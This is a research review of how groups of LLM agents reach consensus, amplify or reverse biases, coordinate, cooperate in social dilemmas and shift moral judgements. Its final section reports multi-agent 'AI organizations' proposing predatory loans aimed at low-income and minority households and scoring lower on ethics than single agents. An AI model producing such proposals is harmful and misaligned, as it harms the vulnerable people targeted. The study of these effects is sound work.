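In one run, the researchers added 35 agents that always supported "biological sex classification" to 50 ordinary agents. The ordinary agents switched to that opinion and kept it after the 35 left. In another run, the researchers added 225 agents that always supported non-renewable energy, but the ordinary agents returned to renewable energy after the 225 left.

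The tipping point explains the difference. Ordinary agents can't tell who is committed, so they respond to the majority in the whole list. If enough committed agents join, that majority passes the tipping point and the ordinary agents start to switch. Once most of them have switched, they form a majority that holds without the committed agents. With "renewable energy", the bias is too strong for the opposite position to be stable, so the effect lasts only while the committed agents are present.

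Moving a group against its members' preference can take many more committed agents than moving it back. For β = 2 and h = 0.2, the equations give about 20 committed agents to move 50 ordinary ones from their favoured option to the other. The group stays there after those 20 leave, but two or three committed agents on the favoured side would be enough to bring it back, provided that someone notices the shift.

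A group shows what physicists call *hysteresis* when its state depends on its past as well as on present conditions. Iron, for example, stays magnetised after the magnet is removed. To measure hysteresis, the researchers gradually changed the number of committed agents from 30 on one side to 30 on the other, and back. With the same number of committed agents, the group could hold either opinion, depending on the direction of the change. Groups switched close to the points the equations predict.

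The gap between the two directions may be partly due to the group reacting slowly. The researchers allowed 50 steps at each level before measuring. If a step is one agent's choice, as it is elsewhere in the preprint, each agent had chosen only about once, and a slow group would show a gap anyway. The runs in which the committed agents left are better evidence, because the group didn't return even after that pressure was gone.

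Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, found a similar lasting effect. Thirty agents running Qwen2.5-3B considered claims about the next day's temperature in Boston, and each agent saw how many of its neighbours had accepted the claim. As the researchers added agents that always accepted the claim, the belief spread to the whole group, and it remained after the researchers removed those agents, even when the claim was implausible.

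However, once an agent had accepted the claim, Banerjee and Moghaddas told it that it already believed the claim and asked whether to maintain or abandon that belief. Their agents may have kept the belief partly because models tend to keep a stated position. De Marzo and colleagues' agents had no information about their own position, so the lasting effect in their experiment must come from the group.

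### What changes when agents discuss?

In all these experiments, agents see only their peers' choices. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) applied the same equation to agents that debate. In one test, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents proposed stock portfolios and revised them over seven rounds after reading each other's proposals. At low sampling temperatures, a moderate preference for US companies turned into a consensus within a round or two. At higher temperatures, the initial preference had less effect on the outcome.

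Okawa treats the sampling temperature T as the magnet's temperature, so β = 1/T. Raising T from 0.2 to 1.0 should then have cut the majority force in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment to a fifth, but they saw no substantial change. The randomness in their agents' choices must therefore come mostly from something other than sampling temperature. It may come from the random names, which make every prompt slightly different. If a model is nearly certain of its answer to any one list, but gives different answers to different lists with the same majority, its average response will be a smooth curve at any temperature.

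In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) studied discussions in about 10,000 groups, most with 32 agents. The agents answered maths questions or responded to political statements, and each had its own expertise or personality. Over eight rounds, they sent each other short messages with their answer and one reason for it. The prompt listed messages from friendly and unfriendly agents separately.

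These groups didn't always follow their initial majority. With GPT-4o mini and Qwen3.5-9B, a clear initial majority weakened or lost its lead in up to about 12% of groups. On maths questions, majorities changed from wrong to correct more often than the reverse. On political statements, more groups moved from left to right than the reverse.

El and colleagues could still predict many individual choices with a version of the magnet formula that gives each agent its own bias and treats friendly and unfriendly contacts separately. They scored accuracy by weighting changes of opinion as heavily as the much more common cases where an agent keeps its opinion, so guessing scores about 50%. The full formula scored 75% to 86% when predicting the next round, compared with 55% to 74% for a formula that used only the group's average opinion. So the average alone is a poor guide when agents hear from different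 peers and trust some more than others.

In El and colleagues' fitted formula, agents with the correct answer had more influence than agents with a wrong one. If every agent in a group could see all the others, this would look the same as a bias towards the correct answer. Suppose each supporter of the correct answer has an influence of 3 and each supporter of the wrong answer an influence of 2. An evenly split group would then move towards the correct answer, as it would if all agents had equal influence but slightly preferred that answer. A positive h could therefore mean that agents already lean towards an option, or that they find its supporters more convincing.

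## How does the number of agents change what the group settles on?

When agents see everyone's opinion, a larger group makes every prompt longer, which can change how each agent responds. In the naming game, an agent sees only its own last five encounters, so its prompt does not grow with the group. Any effect of group size must then come from the encounters. Flint and colleagues used this design to study the effect of group size separately from that of prompt length. The final version of their paper, published in *PNAS* in August 2026, covers GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, each playing with eleven pairs of words such as "he" and "she". According to Quadir, the groups ranged from two agents to a million.

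### Simulating a million agents from one table

Simulating large groups many times would be impractical if every choice required a call to a model. In a group of 1,000, a round has 1,000 encounters and needs 2,000 choices. If agreement takes ten rounds, 1,000 runs would need 20 million calls for just one model, one pair of words and one group size.

Flint and colleagues instead read the model's probabilities once for each of the 1,365 possible histories. The prompt makes the model give its word before its reason, so the word always appears at the same place in the reply. They apply softmax to the scores of the two allowed words at that place and record one probability per history in a table. In each simulated encounter, a program looks up the two agents' histories in the table and draws a word for each agent with the listed probability. A run ends when 98% of the last 3N encounters were matches,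 where N is the number of agents, or after 1,000 rounds.

The table agreed with freely generated answers for nearly all the histories the researchers checked, and in the four exceptions the model still leaned towards the same word. Flint and colleagues also compared whole groups simulated from the table with groups that called the model for every choice. The results were close at every size they tried, for two pairs of words with Phi-4 and one with Llama. But they had only 50 direct runs per size for Phi-4 and 20 for Llama. With 20 runs, chance alone can easily shift a result by 20 percentage points, so the comparison would reveal a table that produced the wrong winner but not a small error.

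The method also prevents the model from reasoning before it chooses, although the prompt asks it to think step by step. The researchers did this to keep the wording of the reasoning from adding biases. Since models often follow their peers less when they reason first, agents that reason before choosing might have a different table.

### One pair of words for each outcome

Groups of 24 agents strengthened, created and reversed preferences, depending on the words. These examples hold for both Llama and GPT-4o:

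| Words | Preference of an agent with no history | Word that groups of 24 favoured |
|---|---|---|
| American, Mexican | Mexican | Mexican, more strongly |
| White, African | None | African |
| straight, gay | straight | gay |

Flint and colleagues compared these results with the original naming game, in which the agents are simple programs. They gave the programs a fixed preference for one word, which applied whenever an agent had both words on its list. Groups of these programs strengthened the preference but never created or reversed one.

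Language models can behave in more ways because their preference depends on their history. An agent uses its solo preference only in its first encounter. After that, its choices come from the other 1,364 entries in the table, which may favour the other word.

Groups of different models can also settle on opposite words when the models have similar preferences alone. All four models had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his" when they had no history, but groups of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 favoured "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama favoured "his". For each word pair, Llama groups of 24 settled on the same word almost every time, while GPT-4o groups of that size had only a mild bias.

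### From near chance to near certainty

GPT-4o's bias was mild because the groups were small. The middle column below shows how often its groups settled on "African" rather than "White". For comparison, the right-hand column shows how often "African" would win a majority vote if each member independently chose it with probability 0.6 and a coin toss broke ties.

| Agents | GPT-4o groups that settled on "African" | Majority vote with 60% support |
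|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 65% |
| 10 | 72.0% | 73% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

The values in the columns are close, so the bias grows with group size about as fast as it would in an ordinary vote among people with a moderate preference. Surprisingly, GPT-4o agents have no such preference until they have interacted with other agents.

Larger groups chose more predictably for every model and pair of words, but the size at which the outcome became certain varied widely. Two Llama agents choosing between "short" and "tall" always settled on the same word, whereas QwQ-32B groups choosing between "Black" and "White" remained somewhat unpredictable up to about 10,000 agents. These thresholds depend slightly on the number of runs, because even if 1,000 runs all end on one word, the other could still have a chance of up to about 0.3%.

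When Llama groups chose between "straight" and "gay", the reversal towards "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more, so a test with four agents would have missed it. Andrea Baronchelli, the study's senior author, therefore told Quadir that developers need to test a range of group sizes.

### Why luck matters less in larger groups

Even if agents have no initial preference between two words, the share choosing one of them in the first round will differ from half by chance, typically by about 0.5/√N, where N is the number of agents. That is 16 percentage points with 10 agents, 5 points with 100 and 1.6 points with 1,000. A bias in the response function doesn't shrink as the group grows. If agents with mixed histories favour one word by a few points, chance can easily outweigh that bias in a group of 10 but rarely in a group of 1,000.

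Small groups also settle sooner. As Flint and colleagues explain, a word that gets ahead by luck in a small group soon fills most agents' histories, and the group agrees within a few rounds. The first choices, which come from the solo preference, therefore strongly affect the outcome. In a large group, neither word gets far ahead by luck, so agents spend longer with mixed histories, and their responses to those histories decide the outcome. This probably helps explain why Llama's reversal needs six agents. Smaller groups may settle on "straight" before the responses that favour "gay" have had much effect.

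Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, turned the contest between luck and bias into a formula. In Tanaka's model, each agent has a probability of saying each of two labels. A speaker says one at random according to its probabilities, and the listener moves its own probabilities a fraction α of the way towards that label. If a small bias h is added to the score of one label, that label wins with probability of about

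P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Nh/α))

A bias of h = 0.01 raises an agent's chance of choosing the favoured label from 50% to 50.25%. With α = 0.2, the group then settles on that label 54% of the time with 3 agents, 62% with 10 and 99% with 100. A larger α makes the outcome more random, because each randomly chosen label moves the listener further. Sending several labels in each message makes it less random, because the listener gets a better sample of what the speaker might say.

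Tanaka also tested GPT-4o in a naming game with no points, using the labels "Dog" and "Cat". The winner varied between runs with 8 agents but was always "Cat" with 800. This is good support for Flint and colleagues' finding because it comes from a different game. The formula fits Flint and colleagues' numbers less well. If we choose h/α to match their 59.9% for three agents, the formula gives 79% for ten agents and almost exactly 100% for a hundred, while their simulations gave 72.0% and 98.1%. One possible reason is that real agents follow the majority in their histories more strongly than Tanaka's modelled agents do, so an early lead is harder to undo.

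Tanaka points out that agreement is poor evidence that a group has reasoned well, because chance can also produce it. This matters for working systems because debates between language models typically involve only three to ten agents, according to Okawa.

### Calculating what a very large group will do

In a very large group, luck averages out and the response function determines what happens. Flint and colleagues describe such a group by the share of agents, x, that have each possible history. The share with history k changes according to the rate equation

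dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

The first term covers agents that leave history k after an encounter, and the second covers agents whose history becomes k. The chance that an agent with history i meets one with history j is xᵢxⱼ, and Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that the first agent then has history k. The values of Pₖ(i, j) follow from the table. For example, if the two agents say "African" with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6, there is a 42% chance that both histories gain a match on "African".

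There are 1,365 such equations, but one is enough for the invented agent from the start of this report, which remembers only one round. Take the version that chooses A with probability 0.40 when alone. It chooses A with probability 0.9 after a miss in which it said A, and 0.8 after a miss in which it said B. After a match, it always repeats its choice. If a share a of a large group chooses A in one round, the share that chooses A in the next is

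a² + 0.9a(1 − a) + 0.8a(1 − a) = a + 0.7a(1 − a)

The share of agents using A keeps growing as long as both options are in use. Starting from 40%, it rises to 57%, 74%, 87% and 95%. Each of these agents prefers B when alone, but a pair settles on A 63% of the time, and a very large group always does.

Flint and colleagues examined what happens with real models when nearly every agent's history contains only one word. Agreement on that word is stable if the few agents with other histories disappear, and unstable if they become more numerous. For most models and word pairs, either agreement on each word was stable or only agreement on the favoured word was.

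In the 2025 preprint's results, both words were stable for all eleven pairs with GPT-4o and Phi-4. A large GPT-4o group that already used "White" would therefore keep it. Agents in new groups of 1,000 all start with empty histories, so every group starts at nearly the same point, on the "African" side of the tipping point, and ends on "African". The near certainty of that outcome applies to new groups and may not apply to groups whose agents have already interacted. With Llama, only "gay" was stable in its pair, so a large group would tend to leave "straight" even if everyone had started there.

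Groups also reach agreement faster when the response function leans toward one option. In Tanaka's model, a group that agrees by luck alone takes a number of rounds proportional to its size, and the time taken by groups of 2 to 32 agents running GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5 was close to proportional. In Flint and colleagues' simulations, the typical time to agreement grew only with the logarithm of group size once the lean began to outweigh luck.

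### Groups that never agree

Large Llama groups often failed to settle on one word when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more". Flint and colleagues found that agreement on either "less" or "more" was unstable. When nearly everyone says one of these words, the few agents that say the other win others over, so the group keeps using both. With "old" and "young", agreement on one word was unstable, and agreement on the other was on the border between stable and unstable.

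Small groups could still agree on these words, because a few agents can go several rounds without a miss. But the simulation stops as soon as a group meets the 98% criterion, so some of these agreements might not have lasted. Similarly, some small Llama groups that settled on "straight" might have moved to "gay" if the simulation had continued, so the six-agent threshold may partly reflect when the runs stopped. This is less of a concern for GPT-4o, because both words were stable.

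QwQ-32B showed the opposite pattern with "husband" and "wife". Large groups always settled, but a few runs with small groups never did. Agreement on the less favoured word was borderline stable, so a small group could stay near it by chance without fully agreeing.

### Why other large groups lose agreement

These results may seem to conflict with the finding that groups stop agreeing above a critical size. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) give an example in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, an updated version of their preprint. They started with 150 Llama 3 70B agents and let each agent choose about ten times. If the group was not unanimous by then, they split it by opinion and repeated the process with each part. The original group kept breaking up, but smaller groups, including one of 25, quickly agreed and stayed together.

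The two setups differ mainly in what the agents see. De Marzo and colleagues show each agent the whole group, so adding agents can change the response function. In the naming game, adding agents changes only how much luck affects the outcome, and the response function stays the same.

The studies also measure different things. Flint and colleagues mainly measure which word the group settles on, while De Marzo and colleagues measure whether the group becomes unanimous. De Marzo and colleagues also removed any preference between the options, so neither could win more often in the long run. If they had left a preference in, larger groups would probably have become more predictable in their experiment too, at least while the majority force was strong enough for a majority to form.

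The two studies also use different standards for agreement. In a group of 1,000 agents with a majority force of 2.5, about seven would disagree with the rest at any moment. The group would almost never be unanimous, so De Marzo and colleagues would place it above its critical size. Yet two randomly chosen agents would match 98.6% of the time, which meets Flint and colleagues' 98% criterion for agreement.

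Agents that see only their own encounters may still fail to agree, as Llama agents did with "less" and "more". In both settings, agreement depends on whether agents keep agreeing once nearly all of them do.

### How far the results extend

Flint and colleagues chose words known to reveal social biases in language models, so their results don't show how often groups would strengthen, create or reverse preferences in general. The groups also chose between only two words. With more words, each would start with fewer supporters, and luck may still affect the outcome at group sizes where it no longer does with two.

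Every agent in a group ran the same model. In a group of different models, agents with the same history could respond differently, and the rate equation would need a separate set of shares for each model. The outcome could then depend on the proportion of each model as well as the number of agents.

Any agent could also meet any other. If agents kept meeting the same few neighbours, they could form local clusters, where chance might matter even in a large group. Equations that assume everyone can meet everyone can fail in such cases. In Itkin's simulated epidemics, a simple equation of this kind worked when that assumption held, but in networks where a few members had very many contacts, it failed near the point where an epidemic takes off.

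The basic pattern held when Flint and colleagues changed the payoffs, the length of the history or the sampling temperature. In another version, agents gave short reasons for their choices, and the histories included these reasons. Groups still developed preferences that their members lacked, and these preferences were still stronger in larger groups. The researchers have not yet established whether such groups also reverse their members' preferences.

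## Can groups coordinate when members must do different things or bear a cost?

In the naming game, copying a partner usually brings the group closer to agreement. Copying doesn't help when agents need to split up, as Lewis's campers do when they look for firewood. Agents running the same model tend to make the same choice for the same reason, so they match easily but collide when they need to differ.

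Suppose N agents choose independently among K options, all with the same probabilities. They are certain to match if they all put their whole probability on one option. But they can never be certain to all choose differently, as Yuan, Fang and colleagues show in *Theory of Scene* (2026). The best they can do is to make every option equally likely, and their chance of success is then

(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K)

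This is 50% for two agents with two options, 22% for three agents with three options, and 0.04% for ten agents with ten.

A second round doesn't necessarily help, because agents that collide may both switch to the same new option. Yuan and colleagues found this with two agents that had to collect eight balls in ten steps without reaching for the same ball. At temperature 0, the agents never finished, even when the prompt called one of them Leader and the other Follower. The labels distinguished the agents but didn't specify who should take which ball. When the prompt told agents to use the scene to divide the task, and then take the part that fitted their label, they succeeded 99.6% of the time across the full benchmark.

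Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told 13 models that they were playing a single round against copies of themselves. Several small open-weight models did well in games that reward matching but came close to the worst possible score in games that reward different choices. But Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did well in nearly all the two-player games. People seem to find it easier to differ than models do. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, cite an experiment that paired 16 models with copies of themselves and rewarded them for choosing differently. The copies matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

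### Adding up to a hidden number

In the group number-guessing task, each agent names a whole number, and the group succeeds if the numbers add up to a hidden target. Agents can't see each other's numbers or communicate, and they all get the same feedback on the total.

Suppose three agents each guess 10 and the target is 36. The total is 30, so they learn that it is 6 too low. If each agent tries to close the whole gap, this happens:

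| Round | Each agent's guess | Total | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 | −6 |
| 2 | 16 | 48 | +12 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | −24 |
| 4 | 28 | 84 | +48 |

The error doubles and changes sign each round. If each agent adds only a third of the gap, they all guess 12 and succeed at once. In general, if n agents each correct a share c of the error, then

next error = (1 − nc) × current error

If n agents each correct a fraction c of the error at the same time, the error shrinks only if nc is between 0 and 2. Three agents must each correct less than two-thirds of it, and ten agents less than a fifth.

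Three agents that choose the same whole number can't reach a target of 37, however well they judge their steps. Their total must be a multiple of 3, such as 36 or 39, so at least one agent has to choose a different number. One agent can close the gap while the others keep their numbers, but the agents then need a way to settle who moves. They can do this at random. If each agent closes the whole gap with probability 1/3 and otherwise keeps its number, exactly one of them moves 44% of the time.

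### People and models on the same task

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared four models with people who had played this game for a 2011 study. Groups of 2 to 17 players had up to 15 rounds per game. In half the games, the feedback gave only the direction of the error ("too low"), and in the other half it also gave the size ("too low by 25").

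The table shows the share of games that each kind of group solved, first with only the direction of the error and then with the exact error. The models reasoned step by step before answering.

| Players | Groups of 2–3 | Groups of 4–7 | Groups of 10–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% → 98% | 48% → 64% | 35% → 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 95% → 100% | 56% → 72% | 30% → 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% → 98% | 100% → 80% | 45% → 30% |
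| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89% → 77% | 56% → 12% | 10% → 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95% → 48% | 76% → 4% | 15% → 5% |

Exact feedback helped people at every group size, and in groups of two or three it cut the average game from 9.3 rounds to 4.3. It also helped DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, but the other three models solved fewer games with it, probably because an agent that knows the exact gap tries to close all of it, as in the example above. Maini and colleagues conclude that the models generally did worse than people, but DeepSeek-V3 did better than people at every group size when the feedback gave only the direction.

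To measure volatility, the researchers compared each change in a group's total with the error that came before it. A slope of −1 means the group corrects the error exactly. People averaged −0.77, so they usually corrected too little, and the models averaged −1.39, so they usually overshot. With an overshoot of 39%, the error would still shrink by 61% each round. But in groups of four to seven, Gemini and Llama had slopes of about −1.9, so the error would shrink by only about 10% each round. A total that starts 30 away from the target would still be about 7 away after 14 corrections, which is consistent with how few games these groups solved. DeepSeek-V3's slope was −1.27, and it solved 80% of its games.

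People changed their numbers less from round to round as the total approached the target, while the models mostly kept changing theirs, a tendency the researchers called an action bias. With exact feedback, 19% of people in the largest groups kept the same number for an entire game, compared with 4% in the smallest. No model agent ever kept the same number for an entire game. When some players do this, the task becomes easier because fewer players have to coordinate.

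People also improved with practice. With direction-only feedback, they needed about 0.9 fewer rounds with each new game. Most of the models showed no clear improvement, although their prompts contained the results of all earlier games.

Simply making agents differ from one another didn't help them coordinate, because their differences also had to fit together. Asking agents to develop a consistent role that differed from the others' increased the number of rounds they took in five of six comparisons. Groups that mixed three models did even worse with exact feedback, and solved no games with four or more players.

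Training had more effect. Maini and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B by rewarding it for keeping its number and giving a coherent reason. The chance that it kept its number rose from almost 0% to almost 100%, and groups often did best with versions in between. That makes sense, since a group tends to overshoot if every member changes its number and can't correct anything if none do.

### Do agents take complementary roles?

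A group can reach the target by luck, so success alone doesn't show that its members have divided the work. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for signs of this in the agents' guesses. The main experiment used groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents, which got only "too high" or "too low" as feedback and didn't know how many others were playing. There were 200 groups for each of three prompts:

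- The plain prompt explained the game and told agents to guess the midpoint of the remaining range.
- The persona prompt added a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music.
- The perspective-taking prompt added a character and an instruction to consider what others might guess, what roles they might be playing, and how to complement them.

Riedl's measure builds on mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For two agents' current guesses X₁ and X₂ and some future outcome Y, it splits into four parts:

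I(X₁, X₂; Y) = U₁ + U₂ + R + S

U₁ is the information about Y that you can get only from the first guess, and U₂ is the information you can get only from the second. R, the redundancy, is what you can learn from either guess by itself. S, the *synergy*, is what you can learn only by combining the guesses. If you flip two coins and Y is whether they match, you learn nothing about Y from one coin but can determine it from both, so all the information is synergy. If the two coins always landed the same way and Y was the side they showed, all the information would be redundancy.

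Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target from each guess, sorted the results into high and low, and measured how well two agents' current guesses predicted the next guesses of both. Short games can produce apparent synergy by chance, so Riedl compared each group with shuffled versions of its own data. Synergy was significant in 37% of groups with the plain prompt, 44% with personas and 18% with perspective-taking, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

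Synergy was least common with the prompt that asked agents to complement each other, so it can't by itself be a sign of useful teamwork, and Riedl doesn't treat it as one. The evidence for perspective-taking comes from two other measures. One is how well three agents' guesses predict the group's next error, which was indistinguishable from zero with the plain and persona prompts but clearly positive with perspective-taking. The other is whether some agents consistently guess higher than others or adjust at a different rate, which was more common with personas and most common with perspective-taking.

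However, the three prompts didn't lead to significantly different success rates with GPT-4.1. Riedl also ran about 100 groups per prompt with each of four other models:

| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and perspective-taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |

Personas seem to have helped Gemini and Qwen3, but adding perspective-taking didn't clearly help any model. Riedl reports that GPT-4.1 groups succeeded more often when they had both high synergy and high redundancy. Riedl also estimates that perspective-taking slightly improved success by increasing synergy, but this estimate falls just short of significance (p = 0.053). The study therefore gives stronger evidence that a prompt can make agents behave differently from each other than that it can improve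 their performance as a team.

Personas may help simply because they make the prompts different, since which characters a group contained had no detectable effect. With the plain prompt, every agent was told to guess the midpoint, which pushes them all to move together. Riedl simulated programs that follow this rule exactly, and they succeeded only when the target was divisible by the number of agents.

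Thinking about the other agents can also go wrong. Qwen3 sometimes found that 8 had been too low and 9 too high, failed to infer that the others had changed their guesses, and reasoned in circles without answering. Riedl reduced this by telling it to repeat its last guess if it kept reconsidering. That instruction makes agents repeat their guesses more often, so it may also have improved Qwen3's coordination.

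### When cooperation costs the individual

In the number-guessing task, everyone wants the same outcome. In a *social dilemma*, the group does best if its members cooperate, but each member can gain by defecting while the others cooperate. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the two-player case. Cooperation is harder in larger groups, because an agent that stops cooperating to punish one defector also hurts everyone else.

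Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied three such games, each lasting 20 rounds:

| Game | What cooperating means |
|---|---|
| Public goods | Giving up 1 point to create 2 points, which all players share equally |
| Collective risk | Giving up 1 point, with 2 points for every player if at least half cooperate |
| Common resource | Taking half as much as a defector from a stock that regrows |

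To avoid calling a model for every move, the researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy in words and then write it as a program. Half the prompts asked for a collective strategy, using words like "altruistic", and half asked for a selfish one. Each program could use the number of others that had cooperated in earlier rounds, but not their identities.

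The programs show how a group can get stuck defecting. A typical selfish program from GPT defects in the first round, and defects permanently after two consecutive rounds in which fewer than half of the others cooperate. A group made up of copies of this program defects in all 20 rounds. A typical collective program from GPT cooperates in the first round and keeps cooperating as long as at least half the group cooperated in the previous round. Copies of it cooperate throughout, but if cooperation ever fell below half, they would all defect from then on. Gemini's typical collective program is more forgiving. After defecting, it has a 50% chance of trying cooperation again in each round, except possibly the last.

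No model's groups did best in every game. In the public goods game, Gemini's groups did well even when every program was selfish, partly because its selfish programs often cooperated in the first round. Claude's and GPT's groups did much worse once the share of collective programs fell to about 40%. In the collective risk game, Claude's groups needed the smallest share of collective programs to do well, about 40%, compared with 45% for GPT's and 50% for Gemini's. Groups with too many collective programs wasted points, because only half the players need to contribute. In the common resource game, Gemini's groups of four did well with any mix of programs, but its groups of 64 reached only about half the possible welfare even when every program was collective. Claude's and GPT's fully collective groups did well at every size.

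Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could copy each other's choice of model and attitude. In each generation, the users' programs played in groups of 4 or 64, and each user compared payoffs with one random other user. The chance of copying that user was

P = 1 / (1 + exp(own payoff − other's payoff))

with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. Equal payoffs give a 50% chance, and the largest possible gap gives 73%. These are the results after 2,000 generations, where welfare is 0% for the worst possible total payoff and 100% for the best:

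| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Small groups protect cooperation because some of them, by chance, contain only collective users. If half of all users are collective, this happens in one of every 16 groups of four on average, and the members of those groups do well, so others copy them. It almost never happens in groups of 64. The model also matters. When groups of four shared a common resource, 84% of users ended up with Gemini, whose selfish programs also did well there.

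Part of the effect of group size comes from the rules of the games. In the public goods game, a contributor gets back half a point for each point contributed in a group of four but only 0.03 points in a group of 64, so the contributor loses nearly twice as much. The result is a reasonable warning about shared resources, where one user's restraint often makes little difference. It isn't evidence that models reason worse in large groups, and the decline also depends on users switching to selfish instructions when these earn more points.

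### When do repeated rounds help?

Agents that make a new decision each round can respond to events that a fixed program wasn't written to handle. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had seven models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds they could see. In the public goods game, agents that saw no past rounds hardly cooperated. Showing them the last two rounds sharply increased cooperation in most models, probably because an agent can only reward cooperation it can see.

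Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, while cooperation in the other 10 stayed at 95% or above. In the public goods game, Llama 4 Scout cooperated 83% of the time with two past rounds in the prompt and 46% with 80. When the researchers replaced the record with an invented one of the same length in which everyone had cooperated, much of the cooperation returned. The decline is therefore mainly due to what the record contains. A single defection stays in an 80-round history long after a two-round history would no longer include it, and each act of retaliation adds another.

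Repeating a game can raise agents' payoffs, lower them, or leave them about the same, depending on how the agents respond to earlier rounds. In a ten-round public goods game in *When Agents Lie* (2026), the average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07 for Claude agents, barely changed for GPT agents (5.12 to 5.03), and fell from 5.99 to 5.21 for Llama agents.

When agents compete for limited space, a shared record can lead them all to make the same choice. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for one or two. Three agents that each went with probability 1/3 would overload a resource with one place in 26% of rounds. Four agents that each went with probability 1/2 would overload a resource with two places in 31%. Smaller models overloaded the resource in 53.8% of rounds and larger ones in 72.5%, although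 the comparison between model sizes wasn't fully controlled.

This benchmark is stricter than it looks, because the agents were told to maximise their own points, and staying away earned a point only if the resource was overloaded. If all the agents chose at random, with odds that none could gain by changing alone, they would overload the resource in 50% of rounds in the first case and 57% in the second. The smaller models therefore did about as badly as we would expect from these incentives, and only the larger ones did clearly worse.

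Chong and colleagues found a similar problem in a small pilot with 11 agents. In each round, every agent saw which side had won recently and chose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side won. A single Gemini 3.1 Pro agent had a slight and uncertain advantage over ten agents running the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The advantage disappeared with two or three Pro agents, and with six, the Pro agents did worse than the Flash-Lite ones, apparently because they tended to choose the same side. Giving each agent a private random number could have helped them choose different sides, but the agents seldom based their choice on it, and the advantage didn't return.

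## Does a team of individually well-behaved agents stay well behaved?

Moral dilemmas often ask whether it is acceptable to harm one person to help several others. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave such dilemmas to six models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. In the solo condition, an agent thought about each dilemma and rated how acceptable the harmful action was, from 1 to 7. In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model were told to work towards a shared judgement. They discussed the dilemma for six rounds, and then each gave a private rating.

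Groups found personal harm, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, more acceptable than solo agents did. Discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 1.8. So if a solo agent would rate an action above 4 half the time, an agent would do so about 64% of the time after a discussion. The shift was largest in Gemma 3 and smallest in GPT-4.1, where it was significant only in groups of three. Ratings of less direct harm, such as flipping a switch that kills someone, didn't change significantly.

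Groups of people shift in the same direction. Keshmirian and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which human groups gave more weight than individuals to an action's consequences, but no less weight to moral rules. The models' pooled results look similar, but individual models differ. GPT-4.1 groups became more favourable only to actions that broke a moral rule and had the best outcome. Llama 3.3 groups became more favourable to some decisions with the worst overall outcomes, which greater concern for consequences can't explain. On a separate questionnaire, five of the six models became more willing to use harm as a means to an end. The researchers also suggest that some groups became more impartial between strangers and people close to them, but the evidence is weak because no model on its own showed a significant increase in impartiality and three showed a significant decrease.

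Philosophers disagree about whether pushing the person is right, so the shift isn't necessarily for the worse. It also may not require a group, because the solo agents had no six-round discussion, and a single agent that argued with itself for as long might have shifted too.

### One consultant against a consultancy

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) partly dealt with that problem by telling their single agent to simulate a discussion among consultants before answering. They compared this agent with an "AI organization", in which agents with different roles communicate and work towards a common goal. Ten of the 12 tasks were to write a business proposal, and two were to write a computer program. In every task, a business goal conflicted with an ethical one.

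The ten consultancy tasks resemble cases in which US federal agencies took action against companies. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25%. It notes that its most profitable customers are often lower-income households and minority communities who extend their loans or pay late fees. One agent working alone refused to target these customers and proposed fairer loans and financial education instead. One organisation of agents recommended targeting areas where households earn less than $45,000, with loans designed to be refinanced every 18 months.

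Language models graded each proposal from 1 to 7 on both business value and ethics. The ethics criteria came from Claude's constitution, a published statement by the AI company Anthropic of how its Claude models should behave. The single agent's bank proposal scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business value, while the organisation's scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business value.

Across the ten tasks, single agents running Claude Opus 4.1 scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than organisations of the same model. Single agents refused more often, and refusals got nearly full marks for ethics, but the gap was still 2.27 points after Shen and colleagues removed all refusals. On a task about growing a social media app, for example, single agents averaged 6.53 and organisations 3.41.

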